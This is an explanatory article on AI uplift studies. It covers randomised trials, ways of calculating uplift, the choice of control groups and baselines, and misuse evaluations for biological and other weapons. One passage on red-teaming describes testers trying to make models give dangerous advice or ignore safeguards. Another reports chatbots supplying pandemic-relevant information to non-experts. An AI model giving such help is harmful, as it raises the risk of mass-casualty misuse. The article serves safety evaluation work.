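# Measuring AI uplift: how much access to AI changes what people can do

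## What an uplift study measures that other AI tests do not

An uplift study is an experiment that tests what people can do with an AI system that they could not do, or could do less well, with the tools they already had. Researchers recruit comparable people, set them all the same task, let some of them use the AI system, and compare the results. The difference is the uplift, which can be zero or negative. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 specialists who had run or were running such studies. It defines the method as measuring how much access to an AI system, or use of it, affects human performance on a task relative to a control group. It also calls the name a misnomer, because some of these studies find no improvement.

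Governments and AI developers increasingly rely on the results of uplift studies when they judge whether a new model is dangerous. They have other tests for that purpose, most of them faster, but those tests don't measure how much access to the model changes what people can do.

### How a randomised trial works

Most uplift studies are randomised controlled trials (RCTs), the design that medical researchers use to test drugs. In an invented example, 200 adults who have never adjusted a bicycle's gears each get an hour to fix a bicycle that shifts badly. The organiser randomly assigns 100 of them to the AI group, who may search the web, watch videos and ask a chatbot questions. The other 100 form the control group, who may search the web and watch videos but have no chatbot. A mechanic who does not know who had the chatbot then rides each bicycle and marks it as fixed or not fixed. In the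 AI group, 60 people succeed, compared with 45 in the control group, so the uplift is 15 percentage points.

Without the control group, the organiser would know only that 60 people in 100 fixed their gears with a chatbot, and might credit the chatbot with all 60, although about 45 would have managed anyway. Without the draw from the hat, people would choose their own group, and those who enjoy gadgets might ask for the chatbot and also be better at repairs. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards for such trials, describes the same problem in the workplace. The employees who take up AI may be the more motivated ones, or the company may have reorganised in the same months, so that AI use and good results rise together although neither causes the other. Drawing lots prevents people's traits from influencing which tools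 they get. The two groups will still differ a little, but only by chance, and statisticians can estimate how large a difference chance could produce.

They express that estimate as a confidence interval. For a difference between two success rates, p₁ in a group of n₁ people and p₂ in a group of n₂, the usual approximate formula for a 95% interval is

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

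The 95% confidence interval for the bicycle trial is 0.15 ± 0.137, or roughly 1 to 29 percentage points. If the organiser repeated the trial many times with new people and calculated an interval each time, about 95 in every 100 intervals would contain the true difference. The result is compatible with the chatbot helping barely or a great deal, but fits poorly with it making no difference, since zero lies just outside the interval. The width depends heavily on the number of people. With 20 in each group and the same success rates, the interval would run from about −16 to +46 points, so the organiser could not rule out that the chatbot made people do worse. With 1,000 in each group, it would run from about 11 to 19 points.

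Researchers often report uplift as a ratio instead of a difference, in which case 1 means no effect, rather than 0. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices biology problems to solve at a computer. Those with access to large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. The whole interval is well above 1, so chance is unlikely to explain the gain. The size of the gain is much less certain, because the top of the interval is more than two and a half times the bottom.

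### A model's score and a person's result

The most common test of an AI system is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. Testers run the model on the questions without involving a user and count how many it gets right.

A benchmark result from early 2025 illustrates the limits of the method. The Virology Capabilities Test consists of questions about practical laboratory methods and troubleshooting failed experiments. According to Zhang and colleagues, test-takers must pick out all the true statements from a list of four to ten, and the virologists used for comparison had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could consult anything except LLMs and colleagues. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of the virologists, who were answering questions in their own specialties.

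That is a comparison between a model and an expert. It left open whether a person with no laboratory training could get anything done with such a model. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, described the gap this way in a February 2026 post. In a benchmark question, somebody competent has already noticed the problem and described the experiment. A novice whose cells are dying in the dish has to notice that something is wrong, describe it, judge whether the model's reply makes sense, and then follow the advice by hand.

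Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, criticize the virology test and LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark, on similar grounds. Both test factual knowledge and short tasks in a tidy digital setting. Neither tests the manual skill that people acquire only by doing the work, or shows whether novices can get expert-level answers from a model. Developers sometimes acknowledge this limit when reporting on their own models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the virology test as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge rather than of the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish. Hong and colleagues then tested 153 novices in a real laboratory and found no significant difference between those with and without LLM access in how many completed the core sequence of tasks.

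Zhang and colleagues argue that a test based on single answers could understate or overstate what users can do with AI. It could understate it because a determined user can talk to several models for hours, check one against another and refine a plan step by step. It could overstate it because an unskilled user can fail to get answers the model is capable of giving. This happened in their own study, where models working alone often outscored the novices using them, even though those novices did far better than the people without AI. Uplift is the difference between how novices perform with a model and without one, which cannot be determined from the model's own score.

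A low benchmark score is more useful than a high one. A model that cannot answer the questions itself is unlikely to coach a beginner through them, and METR notes that until recently companies could cite below-expert scores as a reason to rule out some risks. They could no longer do so once models outperformed experts on most biology benchmarks. A high score does not prove that a model can coach a beginner, so developers needed another kind of evidence.

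Uplift studies take longer than benchmarks. Testers can run an existing benchmark on a new model as soon as they have access to it, but testing another model in a trial means recruiting a new group of people, as one specialist interviewed by Paskov and colleagues pointed out. Trials don't always cost more than benchmarks, though. METR gives the cost of the 153-person trial as $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for creating the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. METR adds that models tend to beat a new benchmark within months, after which the benchmark is much less useful for ruling out risk.

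### Red-teaming and agent evaluations

Like uplift studies, red-teaming involves people. Testers probe a model for failures, for instance by trying to make it give dangerous advice or ignore its safeguards. But red-teaming usually has no control group.

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which students without scientific training spent an hour investigating whether chatbots would help a non-expert cause a pandemic. The chatbots supplied a good deal of relevant information, and the paper concludes that LLMs will make pandemic-class agents widely accessible as soon as scientists credibly identify them. The exercise showed that the chatbots would provide such information, but it could not show how much they added, because no second group of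 students spent the same hour with a search engine. It also did not test whether anyone could have acted on the answers.

Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, make a similar distinction. They write that red-teaming is valuable for discovering how a model fails and for proving that a dangerous capability exists, but that by itself it gives no stable basis for deciding whether the model systematically improves what a population of non-experts can do. One alarming conversation can prove that a capability exists, but showing uplift requires comparing many people's results with and without the AI. Some uplift studies call their participants "red teams" because they play attackers. These studies still count as uplift studies if some of the teams work without the AI.

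Agent evaluations also leave out the human user. The testers give the model a goal and tools, such as a way to write and run code, and record how far it gets on its own. This is the right test for anyone who is worried about AI systems acting by themselves or hopes to automate a job. It is a poor guide to how much a person gains from using the model, because a user might catch an error that would have stopped the model, or might hinder it.

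The same tasks can be used to test models alone and to measure uplift. Zhang and colleagues ran four models ten times each, with no human partner, on a set of long virology design problems, and gave the same set to novices with and without LLM access. Only the comparison between the two groups of novices measures uplift. The conditions for models and novices were also not quite the same, because only the novices received a key scientific paper.

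### Productivity and misuse

Researchers use uplift studies for two purposes. Some studies test whether AI helps people do ordinary, useful work, and Paskov and colleagues list trials on software development, legal services, customer service and academic research. Others test whether AI would help someone misuse it to do serious harm. A large uplift is good news in the first kind of study and a warning in the second. Seven of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues' interviewees discussed dealt at least partly with worst-case misuse by an attacker. Some institutions use the word "uplift" mainly for misuse, and others use it for any gain in performance.

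Much of the misuse work concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. (A radiological weapon spreads radiation or radioactive material without a nuclear explosion.) Gupta and colleagues define CBRN uplift as the increase in a non-expert's ability to plan or carry out high-consequence misuse that the model provides beyond what public tools allow. The comparison with public tools matters most in this definition. In their study, specialists rated some of the model-assisted plans as containing expert-level instruction in each of the four CBRN domains, but the people with the model met the study's test for materially better plans in only one. A test of instruction quality alone would have raised concern about all four domains.

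The two uses also require reading the results differently. A firm thinking of buying a coding assistant can reasonably focus on the average gain across its programmers, and it can measure that gain by testing them. An AI developer worried about weapons is concerned with a few determined people, and an average may hide their gains. The developer also can't recruit these people, so it has to use students, professionals and other volunteers instead. Paskov and colleagues warn that the volunteers' motives and constraints differ systematically from those of real adversaries.

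The earliest biological studies were small and tested only planning. One was the 2023 classroom exercise. In another, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had 15 groups of three people plan biological attacks, some with a chatbot and some with only the internet, using models from summer 2023. RAND published its final report in January 2024, and OpenAI published its own planning study around the same time. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought that RAND may have overstated its findings when it announced that LLMs did not increase the risk of an attack, since the study had tested only planning. Hands-on experiments followed, but few were public, and most of those were pilots with ten participants or fewer, or covered only short tasks. The 153-person laboratory trial ran from June to August 2025. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues published their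 comparison, with 57 novices, and Gupta and colleagues published theirs, with 527 participants. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees, in biology and other fields, ranged from under 20 to nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110.

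## How uplift is defined and calculated

The uplift in the bicycle trial was 15 percentage points, which is the difference between the two groups' success rates. It doesn't mean that any participant improved by 15 points, since each one either fixed the bicycle or failed to. Working out how the chatbot affected individual participants takes further reasoning.

### Two outcomes for each person

In statistics, each participant has two potential outcomes: the result she would get with the AI, written Y(1), and the result she would get without it, written Y(0). If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, her individual uplift is Y(1) − Y(0). It equals 1 if she would succeed only with the AI, 0 if the AI would make no difference, and −1 if she would succeed only without it.

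Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person. Suppose Maria is randomly assigned to the AI group and fixes her bicycle, so her Y(1) is 1. The organiser can't have her repeat the hour without a chatbot, because she now knows how to adjust gears. Her Y(0) and her uplift therefore remain unknown.

The average is easier. The average uplift for all 200 participants is the average of their 200 values of Y(1) minus the average of their 200 values of Y(0). The organiser sees only half of each set. But because the organiser drew lots, the 100 people in the AI group are a random sample of the 200, and their success rate is a fair estimate of how all 200 would have done with the chatbot. The control group's success rate is likewise a fair estimate of how all 200 would have done without it. Therefore

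average uplift = average Y(1) − average Y(0) ≈ success rate in the AI group − success rate in the control group

The last step relies on two assumptions that a random draw can't guarantee. One is that everyone in the AI group receives the same treatment. If the company updates the chatbot halfway through the trial, early and late participants receive different treatments, and the result is an average over both. The other is that participants don't influence one another. If Maria tells a friend in the control group what the chatbot told her, the control group does better and the measured uplift shrinks. If a teacher awards a fixed number of top grades, the measured uplift is too large, because each top grade won with AI leaves one fewer for the control group.

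*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends using the same model version throughout the study, and randomly assigning whole teams or classes where people within them are likely to affect each other. Assigning whole groups means that chance alone can produce a much larger difference than if people were assigned individually, because 30 classes of 80 students contain 2,400 people but only 30 independent assignments.

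### Differences, ratios, odds and times

Researchers can express the same result in several ways. With p₁ as the success rate in the AI group, p₂ as the rate in the control group, and T₁ and T₂ as the average times the two groups take, the usual measures are:

- absolute difference = p₁ − p₂
- risk ratio = p₁ / p₂
- odds ratio = [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₂ / (1 − p₂)]
- time ratio = T₁ / T₂

The name "risk ratio" comes from medicine, where the outcome is usually an illness. Odds are the number of successes for each failure, so a success rate of 75% means odds of 3.

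Two hypothetical studies show how much measures of uplift can differ. In one, AI raises the success rate on a hard task from 5% to 15%, and in the other, it raises the rate on an easier task from 60% to 70%.

| | Hard task: 5% to 15% | Easier task: 60% to 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute difference | 10 points | 10 points |
| Risk ratio | 3 | 1.17 |
| Odds ratio | 3.4 | 1.6 |

For the hard task, the odds rise from 0.053 (0.05/0.95) to 0.176 (0.15/0.85), which is 3.4 times as high. For the easier task, they rise from 1.5 to 2.33.

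In both studies, giving people the AI leads to 100 more successes per 1,000 people. Yet it would also be accurate to report that AI tripled the success rate on the hard task and raised it by a sixth on the easier one. The order reverses if researchers count failures, which AI cuts by about a tenth on the hard task (from 95% to 85%) and by a quarter on the easier one (from 40% to 30%). The odds ratio avoids this problem because counting failures simply inverts it, turning 3.4 into 1/3.4 on the hard task. Its drawback is that people read it as a risk ratio. That does little harm when success is rare, but on the easier task they would take an odds ratio of 1.6 to mean a 60% better chance of success, when the real improvement is 17%.

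Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose the ratio of performance with AI to performance without it as the main measure for misuse studies. They point out that the ratio is easy to understand and has no units, and argue that it therefore allows comparisons between tasks scored in quite different ways. That argument is doubtful, because the highest possible ratio depends on how well the control group does.

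The success rate p₁ cannot exceed 100%, so the risk ratio is at most 1/p₂. On a multiple-choice test with four options per question, people who guess every answer score about 25%. If the control group scores that, even an AI that supplied every correct answer would produce a ratio of only about 4, which is less than the 4.16 that Zhang and colleagues found. If the control group scores 60%, the ratio is at most 1.67.

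The ratio of success rates has a ceiling because no group can score above 100%, and this can make a safety test impossible to fail. Vaccaro and colleagues advise researchers to base their sample size on the smallest effect that would be worrying, and give a ratio of 5 as an example. If more than a fifth of the control group succeeds, no model can reach that ratio, however dangerous it is. The same problem can affect any ratio that a developer adopts as a threshold for concern. The absolute difference also has a ceiling (75 percentage points if the control group scores 25%), but the odds ratio does not, because the odds grow without limit as the success rate approaches 100%.

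If nobody in the control group succeeds, p₂ is zero and the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a "novel-capability flag", a sign that AI has enabled people to do something they could not do at all without it, and say it deserves the closest scrutiny. In a small study, however, a zero may be due to chance. If 5% of people can do a task unaided, a control group of 20 will contain no successes about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). One success in the AI group would then make the ratio infinite.

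Ratios also require a scale with a true zero. Suppose judges rate plans from 1 to 5, and the average is 2 in the control group and 4 in the AI group, so the ratio is 2. If the judges had numbered the same five grades from 0 to 4, the same plans would have averaged 1 and 3. The ratio would then be 3, but the difference would still be two grades.

Lower is better for time ratios, unlike success ratios, and a figure below 1 means that AI saves time. If the AI group takes 40 minutes and the control group takes 60, the ratio is 0.67. Reports may call this a third less time or working 50% faster, and both are correct. People who never finish are harder to account for. Suppose five of the ten people in a control group finish, each in 40 minutes. In the AI group, five similar people finish in 30 minutes each, and five weaker ones, who would have given up without AI, finish in 70. The average time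 among finishers in the AI group is 50 minutes, for a ratio of 1.25. The AI seems to have slowed people down, although it helped every one of them. A time ratio therefore means little unless researchers also report how many people in each group finished the task.

### Being offered an AI and using it

The examples so far assume that everyone in the AI group uses the AI. In practice many people ignore it, so researchers distinguish two effects. The effect of access is the average effect of being offered the AI, whether or not people use it. The effect of use is the effect on those who use it.

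Estimating the effect of use by comparing users with non-users loses the benefit of random assignment, so the two groups may differ in other ways. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a study of Goblins, a mathematics website with an AI tutor, which a school district in Arizona introduced to 6,000 pupils. Those who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread around their average) higher on a year-end test than similar pupils who used it less or not at all. Barshay cautions that the regular users may have been more motivated, and might have done better even without Goblins.

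The other study in her article, a randomised trial at the University of Maryland, shows that the effect of using AI can be hard to measure even with random assignment. The university was considering an AI study assistant for all of its 40,000 students, and the provost asked Jing Liu, an education researcher there, to test it first. In autumn 2025, Liu randomly assigned 15 of 30 instructors to add the assistant to their courses, while the other 15 taught without it.

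*The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) covers the 2,379 students in those courses. Among sections of the same course, access to the assistant lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 36th percentile if grades follow a bell curve. Participation in online course activities fell by 0.90 standard deviations. Another version of the paper, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, also reports that grades fell by 0.29 standard deviations across all courses, including those that the researchers could match only with a similar course, though the evidence for this effect was weaker.

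Playtech's *AI la facultate*, an article on a Romanian news site, reports these effects in grade points. On a scale from 0 to 100, grades fell by 4.12 points among sections of the same course and by 2.88 points across all courses, though the second drop was not statistically significant at the 5% level. The article also reports that only 14.63% of the students offered the assistant ever used it.

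Economists and medical statisticians have a standard method for getting from the effect of access to the effect of use. The effect of access is an average over users and non-users:

effect of access = (share of users × effect on users) + (share of non-users × effect on non-users)

If the offer makes no difference to people who ignore it, the second term is zero, and dividing by the share of users gives

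effect of use = effect of access / share of users

(If some of the control group also gets hold of the tool, the divisor is the difference between the two groups' shares of users.) For the Maryland trial, across all courses, the calculation is

−2.88 / 0.1463 ≈ −19.7 grade points

For every 100 students with access, the total loss was 288 points. If the 85 or so who never opened the assistant lost nothing, the other 15 must have lost an average of almost 20 points each.

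Twenty points is about two letter grades on the usual American scale. It is very hard to believe that the assistant lowered users' scores that much, since about 40% of them had only one session with it. The implied fall in participation is even harder to believe. If the share of users was about the same in the sections that gave the 0.90 figure, the effect of use would be a fall of more than six standard deviations, which hardly ever occurs in data of any kind. If the assistant had instead lowered each user's score by a more plausible three points, the effect of access would have been less than half a point, almost certainly too small for a trial with 30 instructors to detect.

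The arithmetic is correct, so the problem lies in its inputs. The assumption that the offer had no effect on non-users may be wrong. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, argues that if the effects are real, being in the AI group must have changed students' results by some path other than the assistant. Jennifer King Rice, the provost and the paper's senior author, suggested one in an interview for Maryland Today's *Study Suggests More Guidance Needed in Use of AI* (2026). She said students may have taken the assistant's presence as a signal that AI was acceptable in the course and turned to other chatbots. In that case, some of the harm fell on students whom the calculation treats as unaffected, and the division wrongly attributes all of it to the assistant.

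The other possible explanation is chance. Liu randomised instructors, not individual students, so a few strict graders among the 15 instructors with the assistant could have pulled the average down. Dividing by 0.1463 also turns a one-point error in the effect of access into an error of nearly seven points in the effect of use. Bartanen thinks one could reasonably dismiss the findings because of the low usage alone. That seems too strong for the effect of access, which random assignment still protects from selection bias, but low usage is a good reason to ignore the 20-point estimate for the effect of use.

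The treatment also varied between instructors. Liu and colleagues explain that each instructor chose which course materials the assistant could draw on, and whether it gave students direct answers or guided them towards answers. According to Bartanen, only two instructors had the guiding mode switched on at the end of the term. The trial therefore provides little evidence about how that mode would have worked.

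The division is more trustworthy when most people use the AI they are offered and the researchers can keep participants from using other tools. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates learn a new topic with or without access to AI. Access raised test scores by 0.25 standard deviations. According to the July 2026 version of the paper, the students worked in supervised sessions, so they had little chance to switch to other tools. If, say, 70% of those with access used the AI and nobody else did, the effect of use would be 0.25/0.7, or 0.36 standard deviations, which is plausible and not far from the 0.25 the researchers measured directly.

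Whether the effect of access or the effect of use matters more depends on the decision. A university that can offer a tool but can't make anyone use it should look at the effect of access. Oreopoulos and Low tested Khanmigo, an AI tutor, in American schools and concluded that the main obstacle was getting pupils to use it. The effect of use is more relevant to someone worried about misuse, since a person determined to cause harm will presumably use the chatbot if they have access to it.

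### Human alone, AI alone, and the two together

A trial that only compares people with and without AI can't show whether the people using AI contributed anything. Participants who do well with AI may have used it skilfully or copied out its first answer. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore recommend giving the same tasks to at least three groups: people using ordinary tools such as search engines, the AI alone, and people working with the AI.

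With H for the human's performance, AI for the model's and HAI for the two together, they define two ratios:

- uplift ratio: U = HAI / H
- synergy ratio: S = HAI / max(H, AI)

The expression max(H, AI) means the higher of H and AI. Uplift requires only that people do better with the AI than without it, while synergy requires people and the AI to do better together than either does alone.

Suppose that novices solve 10% of a set of problems alone, the model solves 50% alone, and novices with the model solve 40%. The uplift ratio is 4, but the synergy ratio is 0.8, because the novices with the model solved a fifth fewer problems than the model did alone. Now suppose that experts solve 60% of the problems alone and 70% with the same model. Their uplift ratio is only 1.17, but their synergy ratio is also 1.17, which means that the experts and the model solved more problems together than either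 did alone.

The study by Zhang and colleagues resembled the first case, because novices gained a great deal from models that often did better on their own. For misuse, such a result is a reason for caution in interpreting the uplift. The model could have helped the novices more than it did, so the measured uplift could rise without any change to the model if users became more skilled or got better software to work with it. This is less of a concern when people with AI already do as well as the model alone. For a firm buying AI tools, a synergy ratio below 1 instead raises the question of whether the employee should check the work, do something else, or not be involved in that task.

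The AI-alone condition is easy to add when the task is answering questions or writing code, but much harder when the task requires physical work. A chatbot can't move liquid between test tubes, so in a laboratory trial it would score zero on its own unless the researchers gave it a robot. With an AI-alone score of zero, the synergy ratio would equal the uplift ratio and add no information.

### When an average misses the people who matter

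Even a perfectly accurate average doesn't show how many people the AI helped and how many it harmed. In the bicycle trial, 60% of people succeeded with the chatbot and 45% without it. The chatbot may have helped 15 in every 100 people and harmed nobody. But the results would be the same if it helped all 55 who would otherwise have failed and misled 40 of the 45 who would otherwise have succeeded. The trial can't distinguish these cases, or any in between, because each person was observed either with the chatbot or without it, never both.

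A firm buying a coding assistant can accept losses in one team if gains in another make up for them. But if AI enables one person to build a weapon and makes 50 others slightly worse at planning an attack, the effect on the 50 doesn't make up for the danger from the one. Assessments of misuse therefore focus on the worst case, which Vaccaro and colleagues list as one reason findings from ordinary tasks don't transfer easily to misuse.

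A small rise in the average score can accompany a large rise in the number of people who score very high. Suppose people average 40 out of 100 at planning some dangerous task, with a standard deviation of 10, and only a plan scoring above 70 would work. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 14 people in 10,000 exceed 70. Suppose AI then raises the average to 42 and, because some people use it far better than others, widens the standard deviation to 12. The average rises by only 5%, but the number of people above 70 rises sevenfold, to about 98 in 10,000.

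Researchers can look for uneven gains by analysing subgroups, provided that they define the subgroups by traits people had before the trial began. Contractor and Reyes found that the gains in their experiment were concentrated among middle-performing students. In the Maryland trial, Liu and colleagues estimated that first-generation students lost more than twice as much in final grades as other students. Researchers can also compare the best performers in the AI group with the best in the control group to see whether AI raises top performance. This comparison does not show how much any one person gained, because the best performers with AI may not be the people who would have done best without it.

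A bigger obstacle is that detecting rare gains requires large studies. Suppose that 2 of 100 people in the AI group complete a dangerous task and none of 100 in the control group do. If those two would have succeeded in either group, random assignment would still put both in the AI group about a quarter of the time, so the result is weak evidence that AI helped. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 0% to 2%, researchers would need roughly 400 people in each group. Such a trial would be about seven times the size of the median study that Paskov and colleagues discussed.

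## What the comparison group is allowed to use

An uplift figure depends on what the control group could use. In the bicycle trial, the control group could search the web and watch videos, so the 15 points measure what the chatbot adds to those. A specialist whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed made the same point about Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Programmers had autocomplete before Copilot, so a study of Copilot measures what it adds to autocomplete and their other software.

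### Five possible control groups

Paskov and colleagues report that some studies limit the control group to basic internet search or non-AI tools, while others provide human experts or alternative software. The table gives invented results for five versions of the bicycle trial. In every version, the AI group has the web and a new chatbot, and 60% of its members succeed.

| The control group may use | Control group's success rate | Uplift | Question answered |
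|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 40 points | How much do the web and the chatbot add to what people already know? |
| The web | 45% | 15 points | What does the chatbot add to the web? |
| The web and a mechanic on the phone | 70% | −10 points | Can the chatbot replace an expert? |
| The web and last year's chatbot | 52% | 8 points | What does the new model add to the old one? |
| The web and whatever AI they normally use | 57% | 3 points | What would people gain in practice from the new model? |

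A control group with no tools is easy to supervise and suits tasks that people normally do from memory. But it exaggerates the chatbot's benefit, because almost everyone who can use a chatbot can also use a search engine. In the first row, the web alone accounts for 25 of the 40 points.

The internet-only control is common in misuse research, including RAND's planning study and the two biology studies published in 2026. It separates what the AI contributes from what a person could already look up. However, fewer people now work without AI, and some software developers refuse to do so even for a study. The internet can also contain the answers to the test. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, a few novices found questions from two of the benchmarks posted online in full. The researchers stopped collecting data early for one benchmark. For the other, where few questions were affected, they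 asked participants not to look at the answers and trusted them to comply.

Results against human experts are easy to misread as failures. Despite the −10 points in the table, the chatbot took people more than half of the way from what they could do with the web to what they could do with a mechanic's help. In a misuse study, an uplift of zero over a human expert would be alarming, because it would mean the chatbot helped as much as the expert did, and far more attackers can use a chatbot than can persuade a virologist to help them.

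An older model is the right comparison for a firm deciding whether to pay for an upgrade. It is a poor comparison for deciding whether a model is safe, because a model that offers only a small gain over last year's is still dangerous if last year's was. Letting control participants use their normal AI gives the most realistic estimate of what a new release would change. That estimate is also the hardest to reproduce, because the AI people normally use varies from person to person and changes within months.

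### Fixed and moving baselines

A control group belongs to one study, while a baseline, as Paskov and colleagues use the word, is a reference point for comparing uplift across studies or over time. The two can differ if, for example, a trial gives its control group last year's model but the developer wants to know how much more people can do now than before chatbots existed. The developer would then also need an estimate of how much last year's model added.

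*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* notes that many thresholds in developers' safety policies refer to increases in human capability without specifying whether the comparison group already has access to AI.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's policy for managing severe risks from its models. Under this policy, a model reaches the "High" level for biological and chemical risk if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance (relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021)" that enables them to create known threats. A novice here is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. The framework also uses 2021 as an example date in its definition of "net new" risks, which are risks of harm that people could not cause with existing tools and no frontier AI. For AI that speeds up AI research, the baseline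 is OpenAI's own researchers in 2024, who presumably already used AI.

That wording dates from April 2025 and may soon change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, August 2026) reported that a rewrite was under way, but two weeks later OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the framework to the company's newest model.

The framework's biological threshold uses a 2021 baseline, which predates ChatGPT, so it covers everything that chatbots have added since. Because the date is fixed, releasing one model doesn't make the next look safer. However, researchers can't recruit participants as they were in 2021. An internet-only control group is the nearest substitute, but its members search a web that now contains newer guides and AI-written pages, and many have spent years learning from chatbots. If those things help them, the trial will understate how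 much people's abilities have grown since 2021.

A moving baseline compares each model with whatever is already available. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) used one to study the worst-case risks of releasing gpt-oss, an OpenAI model with open weights, which anyone can download and modify. After they trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, it scored below OpenAI's o3, but they concluded that it might marginally increase biological capability relative to other open models. This was not an uplift study, because they tested the models without human users, but the choice of baseline raises the same problem.

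### How small steps add up

Suppose 10% of novices can complete a dangerous task with the tools of 2021, and each of five successive models multiplies the previous success rate by 1.3.

| Release | Success rate | Ratio to the previous release | Ratio to 2021 tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 16.9% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 22.0% | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 28.6% | 1.3 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 37.1% | 1.3 | 3.7 |

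(For the first release, the "previous release" is the 2021 tools.) The last figure is 1.3⁵, or about 3.7. A developer that worries only when a model doubles its predecessor's success rate would never worry, even though the share of novices who succeed has risen from a tenth to more than a third. With the 2021 baseline, the third release would pass that threshold.

Small steps are also hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting the first rise, from 10% to 13%, researchers would need about 1,800 people in each group. They would need fewer than 40 in each to detect the whole rise from 10% to 37%. A developer that ran a trial of ordinary size at every release could therefore report no significant uplift five times in a row.

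Combining the trials can reveal an effect that is too small to detect clearly in any one of them. Suppose five trials with different participants each find a ratio of 1.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.0 to 1.7, so that none clearly rules out a ratio of 1. Multiplying the five ratios gives 3.7, with an interval from about 2.1 to 6.7, which leaves little doubt that people have improved. This only works if all the trials use the same task and similar people.

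It is unclear whether real models add up this neatly. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) examines estimates of biological uplift across several generations of models. The estimates seemed to approach a doubling, then fell with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. They came from small samples and had no confidence intervals, and the paper warns that both the rise and the fall may be noise.

Medical regulation faces the same problem, known as "bio-creep". *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) simulated a manufacturer that keeps submitting updates to diagnostic software. Each update slightly lowered one measure of accuracy and raised another by half as much. Under a policy that compared each update only with the most recently approved version, the software ended up significantly worse than the original at both detecting illness and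 recognising when it was absent.

### The case for counting only added risk

The best argument for a moving baseline is that withholding a model prevents little harm when a similar one is already available. If 37% of novices succeed with a model anyone can download and 38% succeed with a new one, withholding the new model protects almost nobody. Attackers would use the old model, and everyone else would lose the new one's improvements. On this view, a developer is responsible only for marginal risk, the risk its release adds to that already posed by freely available models.

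*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that comparing a new model with other models can help estimate marginal risk, but argues against relying on that comparison alone. As more models come out each year, using existing ones as the baseline could let total risk grow exponentially. The paper's main concern is open-weight models. Unlike a model that runs on a company's own servers, one that people have downloaded can't effectively be withdrawn, so each open release permanently raises the baseline for the next.

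The marginal argument also depends on what counts as available. A downloadable model with its safeguards removed is more useful to an attacker than a model that refuses dangerous requests, even if the two are equally capable. A developer that cites a competitor's well-guarded model to justify releasing its own weights is comparing its model with one whose capabilities attackers can't fully use.

OpenAI's framework uses both kinds of baseline. The threshold for dangerous biological capability uses a fixed 2021 baseline, but the safeguards required above it can change if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements, provided that this doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk, that it announces the change, and that its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's. These conditions make a race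 to the bottom less likely, but OpenAI's safeguards still depend partly on the conduct of a less careful company.

I think the marginal argument is sound for a single release but not as a standing rule. Each developer can be right that its own release adds little to what others' models already provide, while the total gain keeps rising. A trial could measure both the added gain and the total by giving one group the internet only, another the best freely available AI, and a third the new model. In the example, the fifth release would show a gain of 8.5 points over the fourth and 27 points over the internet, provided that internet-only participants still did as well as people with 2021 tools. The obstacle is that telling two similar models apart takes far more participants than telling either from a search engine.

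### How AI reaches the control group

Researchers have to make sure the control group uses only what it is allowed to use. People in a drug trial who don't receive the drug usually can't get it elsewhere, but anyone with a phone can use a free chatbot. For that reason, one of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees expected cheating to be much more of a problem in uplift studies, especially when the control group may use the internet but not AI.

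Contamination can happen without cheating. Suppose a woman in the bicycle trial's control group types "gears skip when I pedal" into a search engine. It shows an AI-written summary above the links, with advice to tighten the cable. She has received AI help without opening a chatbot, perhaps without noticing. She then opens a note-taking app to list the steps, and its built-in assistant offers to complete the list and adds one she had missed. With ten minutes left and the gears still skipping, she asks a chatbot on her own phone, which is the only one of these actions that is clearly cheating.

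The control group can also get AI advice second-hand, as Maria's friend might. Paskov and colleagues call this spillover and say it is a particular risk in classrooms, laboratories and workplaces.

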